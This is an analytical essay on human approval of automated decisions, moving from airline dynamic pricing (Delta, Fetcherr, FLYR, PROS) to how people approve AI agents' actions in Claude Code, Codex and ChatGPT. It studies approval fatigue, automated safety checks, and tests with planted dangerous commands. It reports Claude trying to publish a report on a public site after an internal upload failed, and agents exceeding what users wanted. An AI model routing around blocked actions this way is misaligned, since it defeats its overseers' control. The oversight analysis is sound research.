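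The Lufthansa Group began working on dynamic pricing with PROS in 2014 and started using continuous prices in several sales channels in 2020. In 2024 PROS launched another product with the group, Request-Specific Pricing. It combines neural networks with generalised linear models, which add up weighted features of a search, such as the number of days before departure, and turn the total into a probability. The weights change as the models learn, so within a few months a model could differ noticeably from the one an analyst approved, even if nobody had edited it.

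Florian Martin, who heads commercial offer methods and automation at Lufthansa Group, told a PROS customer conference in 2024 that an earlier in-house version had raised revenue by 2.3% and the new one by 5.2%, not counting the gain from continuous pricing. PhocusWire's article calls the first figure "physically significant", presumably a mishearing of "statistically". Statistical significance would suggest a proper comparison, but the article doesn't describe one, and it ends by promoting PROS's products. In its own analysis, PROS estimates a gain of only 1–3% from adding customers' willingness to pay to the forecast.

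McBride also credits PROS with a 7% increase in revenue on leisure routes at Hawaiian Airlines, and says the airline's analysts "didn't have to do so much". Hawaiian changed systems in 2021–22, when travel was recovering from the pandemic, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be nearly worthless. The remark about analysts is easier to believe, but it doesn't show whether the work they stopped doing was useful or merely repetitive.

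### Changing the price instead of the forecast

Airline analysts who wanted higher prices used to raise the demand forecast and hope the system would respond as they intended. FLYR's *Analysts Leverage Technology to Go Beyond Revenue Management* describes how an analyst can instead pick a set of flights and add $10 to the price directly, for instance because bookings are ahead of the expected pace.

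With only a few filed fares, analysts often couldn't make such a small correction. On the earlier 100-seat flight with fares of $150 and $400, an analyst who raised the forecast pushed some customers from the lower fare to the higher one, an increase of $250. Adding $10 is a much smaller change, and the analyst can see it.

As with a forecast change, an analyst who adds to the model's price won't know whether the increase helped. The analyst may also count the same news twice. If bookings run ahead of the expected pace, a model that learns from bookings may already have raised the price for that reason. The model might raise a $180 fare to $188 and the analyst might then raise it to $198, although the strong bookings justified only one of the two increases.

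FLYR says analysts often agree with 90% or more of its automatic pricing decisions, and that its dashboard flags the remaining 10% of flights that may need attention, which is a form of review by exception. FLYR doesn't say whether analysts examined the routine prices or just left them alone.

How the software groups flights determines whether anyone can review the other 10%. According to FLYR, a typical analyst looks after 20 to 40 markets, meaning pairs of cities. An analyst with 30 markets, two flights a day in each and 330 days of departures on sale has 19,800 flights. Checking a tenth of them, or 1,980, at a minute each would take 33 hours. But FLYR's dashboard groups each market's flights by month of departure, so 30 markets over 11 months make 330 groups. Checking a tenth of those, or 33, at three minutes each would take about an hour and 40 minutes, but the analyst would be judging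 a month of flights at a time.

Some of the automation covers flights that analysts were not reviewing. FLYR points out that analysts often have no time to look at flights between 200 and 120 days before departure. Many airlines use blanket rules for that period, and these can go unreviewed for months. A system that prices each of those flights separately therefore does not remove any human sign-off.

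### Delta and Fetcherr

Delta Air Lines was the first US airline to say publicly that it used AI for dynamic pricing, according to AirlineGeeks' *Delta Expanding Use of AI to Set Ticket Prices*. Delta's supplier is Fetcherr, an Israeli company whose other customers include Virgin Atlantic, WestJet and Azul. Delta announced the project to investors on 20 November 2024. Glen Hauenstein, then its president, said that Fetcherr was pricing about 1% of "our network" after the two companies had worked together for most of a year.

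In Delta's *Q2 FY2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Hauenstein gave a new figure of "about 3% of domestic" and a goal of about 20% by the end of the year. The earlier 1% and the new 3% may not have the same base. If the 1% referred to the whole network and all of it was domestic, it represented more than 1% of domestic flights, so coverage had less than tripled.

It is unclear whether Delta reached 20%. Chief executive Ed Bastian gave no coverage figure when he discussed AI on Delta's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), and in late August *Delta's AI Ambition Puts Dynamic Pricing Back Under Scrutiny* (Fisher, 2026) still cited the target from the year before. The July 2025 figure of 3% therefore seems to be the latest coverage Delta has reported publicly.

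According to the aviation news site PaxEx.Aero, Hauenstein said Delta generally matched competitors' fares because it didn't know how much more customers would pay for its brand in each market. He asked whether the airline could add $20 to its fares to Tokyo without losing market share, and then $40. He said Fetcherr's software was testing such increases in "real time now".

An analyst could run the same test by hand, but the results would be hard to interpret. If 1,000 people normally buy a $1,000 ticket, a $20 increase raises revenue as long as Delta loses fewer than about 20 of them. Chance alone typically moves sales by about 32 in either direction. Even if Delta knew exactly how many customers to expect, it would need around 10,000 before a 2% loss stood out clearly. This helps explain why Hauenstein told investors in July 2025 that the models needed training and many opportunities to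 try different prices. For the same reason, a person asked to approve a single $20 increase would have almost no evidence to judge it by.

Delta also controlled the risk by limiting how much of its network the software priced. Hauenstein warned in 2024 that bad data could make the system "very dangerous", and said Delta was trying not to put too much revenue at risk at once. In July 2025 he said the project was in a "heavy testing phase" and that he did not want to rush and risk "unwanted answers". If the software's errors cut revenue by 5% wherever it set prices, Delta would lose 0.15% of domestic revenue at 3% coverage and 1% at 20%. Someone at Delta has to approve each expansion, which may be the most important sign-off left in the project.

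### A "super analyst" or a decision-support tool

Delta described the software to investors and senators in rather different terms. At the investor day, Hauenstein called it a "super analyst" that worked "24 hours a day, seven days a week", using the information an analyst sees to simulate what prices should be. He also called the project a full re-engineering of how Delta would set prices.

Senators Ruben Gallego, Richard Blumenthal and Mark Warner wrote to Delta in July 2025 about its plans for machine-learned pricing. Delta executive Peter Carter replied on 31 July that the software was a "decision-support tool" that gave information to analysts, "who oversee and fine-tune the recommendations" (Delta, 2025). He said Delta was still evaluating it in domestic and international test markets.

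The two descriptions suggest different things about sign-off, but several arrangements would fit both:

| Analysts' role | Fits a "super analyst" that works day and night? | Fits analysts who "oversee and fine-tune"? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each recommendation | Poorly, since prices would wait for staff | Yes |
| Reviewing exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Setting limits | Yes | Yes, if limits count as fine-tuning |
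| Auditing results only | Yes | Only the "oversee" half |

Carter's figures make it unlikely that people could approve every fare at larger scale. He wrote that tens of millions of fares are on sale at any time and that Delta files fares several times a day with ATPCO, a company that distributes airlines' fares. If 10 million of those fares are Delta's domestic ones, checking 3% of them once, at five seconds each, would take about 417 hours, or a week's work for ten or eleven analysts. Checking 20% would take nearly 2,800 hours, or a week's work for about 70. Analysts could have approved prices in a small trial, especially in batches, but they could hardly have kept doing so at 20% coverage with several filings a day.

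The benefits Carter listed include fewer manual processes, faster price changes, and analysts free to concentrate on high-priority tasks. Delta would lose much of this if an analyst had to approve every price.

Both descriptions can therefore be true, most easily if analysts set limits and correct unusual prices while the rest go on sale without approval. But "recommendations" would then mislead anyone who takes the word to mean prices that a person must accept first. The two men were also describing different periods. Hauenstein described what Delta hoped to build over several years, and Carter described a trial covering a few per cent of flights, so Carter's account could have been accurate in July 2025 and out of date a year later.

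Delta could settle the matter by saying what happens to a Fetcherr price if no analyst looks at it, but it doesn't appear to have told either audience.

Delta's longer-term plan would make human approval harder still. Leff (2026) explains in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* that Delta wants to merge fare filing and availability control into "offer management", in which a search returns a single calculated price. A person would then have no separate fare menu to sign off, unless the airline kept one as a set of limits.

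### Bastian's remarks on profits

In August 2026, Bastian discussed AI with Scott McCartney on the podcast *Airlines Confidential*. Leff, an airline blogger, published long quotations from the interview. Bastian said "if we could take two, three, four points of our cost down" over several years, Delta's profit margin might go from 10% to 15%, a 50% improvement in profit. Cost savings of two to four points would bring the margin only to 12–14%, so the rest would have to come from revenue. He mentioned revenue as another possibility, through better decisions on "how you manage different buckets", although Delta plans to do away with fare buckets.

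Fisher notes that Bastian was talking about maintenance, crew scheduling and daily operations as well as fares, so his remarks can't be used to estimate what Delta expects from automatic pricing alone.

Leff writes in his headline of a different ticket price for every passenger, and in his article he describes Delta as removing humans from some loops. Bastian says neither in the remarks Leff quotes. He said that he prefers the term "augmented intelligence" and that it would make "our people smarter and better". Leff may be right about where Delta is heading, but he bases his reading partly on Delta's earlier investor presentation and on office cuts at United Airlines.

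A month earlier, Bastian had been more cautious. On the July 2026 investor call, he said technology would make Delta more efficient, but he didn't know whether it would help the airline grow. He said a meaningful effect might take "another year or two". Delta's revenue per unit of capacity had just risen by 12.4%, which its executives credited to fare increases after a sharp rise in fuel prices and to limited growth in the number of seats. Such large changes would make it hard to see the effect of new pricing software on a small part of the network, unless Delta compared similar routes with and without it.

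### Personalised prices are a separate question

Public debate about Delta has mostly been about whether it uses personal data to set individual customers' fares, which is a separate question from whether a person approves those fares. Software could add $20 to every customer's fare without using personal data or getting anyone's approval. A manager could also approve a personalised pricing rule that charges frequent business travellers more.

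If an airline calculated a new price for each person at the moment of the search, nobody could approve that price in advance, but people could still approve the pricing rule, the data it uses and the maximum price.

Carter told the senators that Delta has never used, is not testing and does not plan to use any fare product that sets individualised prices from personal data. He added that the airline gives Fetcherr no personal information and that customers can compare fares without signing in. Critics point to Delta's 2024 investor day, where Hauenstein said that the airline would eventually have a price available "to you, the individual", quoted in Fortune's *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* (2025).

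Leff calls Delta's reply technically careful but misleading because, in his view, it covered only current practice. This is not quite fair, since Carter explicitly included Delta's plans. But Carter denied only setting prices based on personal data. An airline could still calculate a separate price for each search from the route, dates and length of stay, and an investor might reasonably understand that as a price for the individual.

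In December 2025, Warner, Hawley and colleagues (2025) raised the subject with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. The senators quoted Fetcherr's description of pricing that would use "factors like customer lifetime value, past purchase behaviors" and the context of each search. The quotation is evidence of what Fetcherr hoped to sell, but not of what Delta bought.

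In July 2024 the FTC had ordered eight firms, including the pricing-software company PROS, to explain how they used personal data in pricing, as Fortune (2024) reported. On 19 August 2026 it published a proposed enforcement policy for public comment. Under the policy, it would be potentially unfair or deceptive for a company to use personal data to set a price without clearly disclosing it, where customers reasonably expect the price not to vary in that way, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026). The policy may largely not apply to airlines, because the Department of Transportation, not the FTC, has authority over their unfair and deceptive practices, as Leff points out.

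On 28 October 2026, the FTC announced that it had ordered Delta, United, JetBlue and six other companies, including Uber and Walmart, to provide information about personalised pricing. Airways Magazine's *FTC Demands Pricing Data From Delta, United and JetBlue* explains that the agency used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders do not imply that any airline broke the law.

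The companies must identify their pricing tools, suppliers and data, and explain how personal information affects the price. They must also describe what they tell customers and how the methods affect revenue. Most questions go back to January 2023, and some about research and testing go back to 2021, which would cover all of Delta's work with Fetcherr. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order, so the first replies are due no earlier than 12 December 2026. Delta and JetBlue have again denied using personal data to set individual fares.

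On 12 August 2026, Representative Frank Pallone wrote to eight US airlines, including Delta, about pricing and asked for replies by 25 August, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Presses U.S. Airlines for Answers on Surveillance Pricing* (2026). Most of his questions concern personal data, but according to a news story carried by the trading platform Webull, he also asked how often AI changes prices and whether people review the fares that algorithms generate. It is unclear whether any of the airlines has answered that publicly.

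## How people approve the actions of AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Pallone asked whether people review the fares that algorithms generate. The same question is easier to answer for AI agents, because many of them have to ask a person for permission before they act, and the software records the answer. In 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people respond to these requests in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and independent researchers surveyed developers and collected logs of their work. Most of this evidence comes from programming, where people first used agents on a large scale.

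### What an approval step does

An AI agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command, the software around it carries out the action, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. An approval step pauses the loop to show a person the proposed action, which the software carries out only if the person allows it. A programmer who asks an agent to tidy up a project might see a request to delete a folder, and could allow it, refuse it, or let such commands run without approval in future.

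Reviewing an agent's finished work is a separate check from approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can run a command that deletes data, or read a file of passwords, without leaving any trace in the code it produces.

Users can usually choose how much an agent may do before it asks for approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for apps connected to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, describes three modes for its coding agent, Codex. Claude Code has similar modes.

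| Setting | What the agent can do without asking a person | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing | Apps connected to ChatGPT |
| Allow reading | Read information | Apps connected to ChatGPT |
| Allow low-risk actions | Take actions that the software rates as low-risk | Apps connected to ChatGPT |
| Ask at the boundary | Edit files and run routine commands in one workspace | Codex |
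| Automatic review | Take actions that an automated check allows | Codex, Claude Code |
| Full access | Take any action the product supports | Codex, Claude Code, some connected apps |

The choice greatly affects how many requests a person sees. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the agent originally asked by default before every file write and every command. If an agent edited 30 files and then downloaded a package from the internet, the user would get 31 requests under that default, but only one, for the download, under Codex's "ask for approval" mode.

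### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Automatic approval was not yet the default, so part of the increase may come from people who had always wanted it but took a while to find the setting. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

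Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary, instead of approving each action beforehand.

That is probably true of some users, but the reasons for interrupting suggest that users were mostly steering the work. In 32% of cases they wanted to add missing information or correct the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow or doing too much. Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. Interrupting is also a poor defence against a single bad command, which can delete a folder before anyone has read it.

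Anthropic looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. A person was involved in 67% of actions in complex tasks and 87% in the simplest ones. Claude made these estimates from limited context, so they could leave out people who checked the results later.

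Independent data show a similar rate of interruption. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, most of them with Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. The agents took about nine actions per turn on average, so users interrupted roughly once every 190 actions.

Users objected far more often once a turn was over. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. The study's findings differ from Anthropic's on how often the agent checks in by itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, but in these logs it asked in only about 3% of turns. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, which may explain some of the difference.

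### Whether people read the requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Most requests are harmless, so the 97% approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't show whether anyone was checking. It also doesn't show that users catch the rare dangerous request. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user could refuse 30 harmless ones for other reasons, approve the dangerous one and still approve 97% overall.

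Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. This suggests that they read some of what they are shown, though rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a different one. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the whole task in plain language before any work is done.

An experiment gives much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. It told them they were taking part in a coding study but didn't say what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, which uses an AI model to judge each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

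The human testers added almost nothing to the automated check, which blocked all but six of the commands they refused. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This may be due to fatigue, but people who click quickly also get through more requests, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

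The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers would probably be more careful with their employer's database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic review the default. Still, even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would miss most of them.

The automated check did somewhat less well on real cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 occasions when Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and it missed 17%, or about nine. It often identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, though the experiment suggests that few people do.

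*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar test for companies that rely on human approval. A company would mix wrong proposals in with the real ones, block them before they took effect, and count how many the reviewers caught. It would also record how long reviewers took and how often they edited or rejected a proposal. If approval turns out to be a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest.

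### Claude Code stops asking by default

Many users had already found ways to see fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain commands without asking. Some rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows every Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can run other commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command outright and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules. The total is 48% of users in the first case and about 24% in the second.

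Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off, so the alternative to automatic review was often no review.

Anthropic introduced automatic review, which it calls auto mode, as a preview in March 2026 and released it to all Claude Code users in July. From 14 August, it was the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

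The check is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. This is review by exception, although the user may no longer be watching when the requests arrive.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

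Some people still approve certain kinds of work themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding and often has three or four sessions running at once. But when Claude Code reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and checks each review himself. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which are the ones customers use.

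### Reviewing the code instead

A developer who no longer approves each action can still review the code at the end. That review matters more as agents write more of the code. In 41% of the sessions in Baumann and colleagues' logs, agents wrote over 99% of the code that users saved to their projects. The monthly share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

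Users kept 65% of what the agent wrote in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 56% in sessions where they wrote some of it themselves. The agent may have done better work when it wrote nearly everything, or users may have checked it less. A scanning program found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in those sessions and 0.15 in the shared ones, which suggests that users checked less, although the tasks may also have been different.

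Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how closely they checked their agents' code and actions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The 61% includes every developer who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, so the share for any single type was lower. It was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, though at 21% of all developers it was still high. It was highest, at 36%, for using the internet or connected tools.

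Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

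These are people's own accounts of their habits, and the sample is not representative. The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people finished too quickly to have answered properly. Developers who compared the old and new versions of a file were less likely to approve several risky types of action with little scrutiny, perhaps because the comparison gave them something specific to check.

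In code review, 69% of the developers agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, written by agents for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so the true share with human review is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

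Agents' code seems to take people more effort to review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code by people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, even though pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. Some of the comments may have come from other agents, and developers may give agents simpler tasks.

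### Email and purchases

Personal agents bring approval requests to people who don't write software. OpenAI launched its personal agent, Dots, in September 2026. A Dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working while its user is away. Its tasks include scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A Dot asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026).

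A new Dot can use only its own computer, and it asks for access to other tools when a task requires them. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees found these requests natural and not annoying after a few days' use. The requests are for access to a tool, however, so a user who lets a Dot use an email account has not necessarily seen the emails it will send.

OpenAI says some actions in connected apps may need extra review, such as sending an email, deleting a file or making a purchase. ChatGPT can show a card that describes the proposed action, with buttons to refuse it or allow it once. For some personal accounts, the card also has an "Always allow" button, so someone who wants to send one email can give up the chance to check later ones with the same click. OpenAI doesn't offer this button to members of managed workplaces or for actions that need additional safety review.

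At work, the person who sets the approval rule may not be the one who uses the agent. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change something need human approval by default, but the agent's author can change this setting. A colleague who uses the agent later might never see an approval request.

Purchases have the strictest approval step. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced in November that its Dots AI agents could make purchases for US Pro subscribers, with a security check for each one. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the payment with a step such as a face or fingerprint scan.

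This approval should work better than most approvals in coding, because people make few purchases a day, understand a list of items and a total, and are spending their own money. However, the fingerprint proves only that the phone's owner was there, not that they read the list. OpenAI also expects users to delegate more of the process over time, so they may not keep approving every purchase. There seem to be no public figures on how often Dots users approve or refuse requests.

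### Rules that favour human control

Products are asking for approval less often, but some rules put more weight on human control. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its AI models ranks human control above finishing a task, though this ranking does not by itself require more frequent approval. The ranking matters most when a person or a safety check refuses an action and the agent could reach the same goal another way. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Under Microsoft's ranking, an agent should leave the report where it is if the only remaining route would bypass human control.

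The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Providers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A company whose staff approve everything by reflex would therefore have trouble arguing that its oversight was effective.

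The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. Its main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that sifted job applications would count as high-risk, but one that edits code or buys groceries normally would not.

The oversight duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

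## What the pricing history predicts for AI agents

The EU's AI Act leaves most agents free to act without approval at each step, so the people who build and use them decide when an agent has to ask. Airlines and hotels have made similar decisions since the 1980s. Their experience suggests five predictions about agents:

1. Approval goes first where decisions are many, small and reversible.
2. It gives way to exceptions and limits before it vanishes.
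3. Where the law rewards formal approval, it outlasts real review.
4. People who lose approval influence the inputs instead.
5. Staff cuts make a return to approval costly.

Some of the predicted changes had already happened in programming by late 2026, so data from Claude Code can show whether the predictions fit but not whether anyone could have made them in advance. Other fields will provide fairer tests because agents have done less work in them. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions, and no other field for more than a few per cent.

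### What a check is worth

Checking a proposed action takes time, which is well spent only if the check prevents enough harm. As an illustration, with invented numbers and no claim to be an established formula, a check pays while

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the check.

Suppose that 2% of a hotel system's recommendations are wrong, each wrong price loses $30, and a manager who checks every recommendation catches half of the wrong ones. Each check then saves an average of 2% × 50% × $30, or $0.30. If a check takes thirty seconds and the manager earns $40 an hour, it costs $0.33, so the hotel is slightly better off without it.

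Suppose an agent proposes changes to a company's customer database. Only 0.1% of them are harmful, but a harmful one costs $50,000. If a person again catches half, each check saves an average of 0.1% × 50% × $50,000, or $25, and would be worthwhile even if it took half an hour. Checking the agent's work is worth about 80 times as much as checking the hotel's software, even though the agent is wrong only a twentieth as often.

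This result depends heavily on the share of errors that people catch. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would reduce the value of a check to $6.80. They also added only 0.6 percentage points to what the automated check stopped alone. If a company already had such an automated check, each approval by people like these testers would save $0.30 (0.1% × 0.6% × $50,000), again less than the cost of 30 seconds of their time. Adding human approval to a good automated check is therefore worth the money only if people read more carefully than the testers did, or if an error costs more than $50,000.

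### Why a long run without overrides can mislead

People often stop checking because nothing has gone wrong for a while. At the hotel's 2% error rate, the chance of 1,000 correct recommendations in a row is about one in 600 million, so a run that long would be excellent evidence that the software's error rate is below 2%. At the agent's 0.1% rate, the chance of 1,000 harmless changes in a row is 37%. Ruling out a 0.1% rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harmless changes in a row. An agent with that rate would cause an average of $150,000 of damage over 3,000 unchecked changes.

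A run without overrides is weaker evidence than a run without errors, because the user may have missed some errors. If the user catches half of the harmful changes, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 changes without an override. If the user catches 13.6%, the chance is 87%. The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same. The US airline's pricing rule hardly changed in 25 years, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so an agent's record soon goes out of date.

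Users also choose how closely to check, and they have less reason to check closely as errors become rarer. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this choice for a superior and a subordinate. The superior can always overrule the subordinate, but has to spend time learning about the options first. A superior who hasn't done so accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, while the superior keeps only formal authority, the right to decide.

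In the model, the superior learns which option is best with probability E, and that option is worth B. The subordinate finds something to propose with probability e, and the proposal is worth a share α of B on average. The superior keeps investigating until

(1 − αe) × B = marginal cost of E.

Software nearly always has a proposal, so e is close to 1, and the left-hand side is the average loss from accepting the proposal unread. Suppose that a wrong proposal is worth nothing and that the marginal cost rises in proportion to E. If the superior investigates half of all proposals when 10% are wrong, the model gives these results when the software improves:

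| Share of all proposals | When 10% are wrong | When 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 50% | 5% |
| Overruled | 5% | 0.05% |
| Wrong but accepted | 5% | 0.95% |

The software makes a tenth as many errors, but the superior also checks less, so the damage falls only to about a fifth of its earlier level, while overrides fall to a hundredth. A company that judged its agents by the override rate would greatly overestimate how much they had improved.

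Aghion and Tirole also find a benefit in lighter supervision, since a subordinate who expects to be overruled makes less effort to look for good projects. It isn't obvious that an AI agent would make less effort because a person might refuse its proposal, so this argument for delegation may not apply to AI agents.

### Small, reversible actions lose approval first

Checking every decision takes more work when there are many of them, and errors do less harm when the stakes are small and the decisions are easy to reverse. American Airlines, with millions of seats to control, automated its booking limits in the 1980s, but many hotels with a few hundred prices kept approving them for decades. Marriott automated ordinary room availability but still asks hotels to approve group prices outside the agreed range. In a study of a large fashion retailer cited by Garcia and colleagues, Caro and Sáez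 de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found that the number of prices managers had to set strongly affected how closely they followed the software's recommendations.

Claude Code fits this pattern. In auto mode, the agent can edit files inside a project without even an automated check, because version control saves earlier versions and users can review the changes. Anthropic explains that most commands, web requests and changes outside the project go through that check. Purchases through ChatGPT, which are rarer and harder to undo, still need the user's approval.

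Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions, or eight in 1,000, were irreversible. If those eight are as risky as the database changes above, checking them saves $25 each. If an error in any of the others costs only $5, checking all 1,000 actions would cost $333 and save about $202. Checking only the eight would save $200 for less than $3, but someone would first have to identify them correctly.

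People don't always give the most attention to the decisions that matter most. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), whose model Garcia and colleagues discuss, expected a busy decision maker to concentrate on high-stakes projects and leave the rest to the machine. Managers at the nine European hotels looked more often at large price changes, but they also copied them more often. Users of AI agents were likewise less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. If so, the number of decisions affected users' involvement more than the importance of those decisions did.

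The prediction would be wrong if users kept approving file edits but let agents pay bills or delete backups without asking. ChatGPT's "Always allow" button for email could become an early counterexample, because nobody can reliably take back an email to a customer.

### Exceptions and limits as a middle stage

A company that stops checking everything can still check selected cases or limit the loss from each error. American did the first when it introduced review by exception with DINAMO, and hotels that turned on autopilot could do the second by keeping a minimum and maximum price. If the hotel's software could flag the 5% of recommendations that contained half of the errors, 20% of the flagged ones would be wrong. Checking a flagged recommendation would then save 20% × 50% × $30, or $3, about nine times what the check cost.

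Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate starts a project without approval and the superior can stop it later at some cost. The superior stops it only if the loss from continuing would be greater than that cost. If undoing an agent's work takes $200 of a programmer's time, for example, the company will leave a $50 mistake in place but undo a $5,000 one. The arrangement works only for actions that someone can still undo.

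Interrupting an agent is a form of contingent delegation. Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions but interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are defensible, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still had no interruption. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

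Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which people check proposals less as the proposals improve. Interruptions may therefore replace approval for a while and then decline too.

Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An agent's log shows more activity than the displays in those experiments, but a user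 who leaves an agent running for 45 minutes is probably doing something else.

Users may also skip the middle stage, review by exception. Many Claude Code users had gone straight from approving actions to turning off all permission requests, and review by exception became common only after Anthropic built auto mode and turned it on for them. Some hotel software also offers price limits but doesn't flag unusual prices. The prediction therefore depends on vendors providing review by exception, and it would fail if many users switched auto mode off to give the agent full access again.

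### Approval without review

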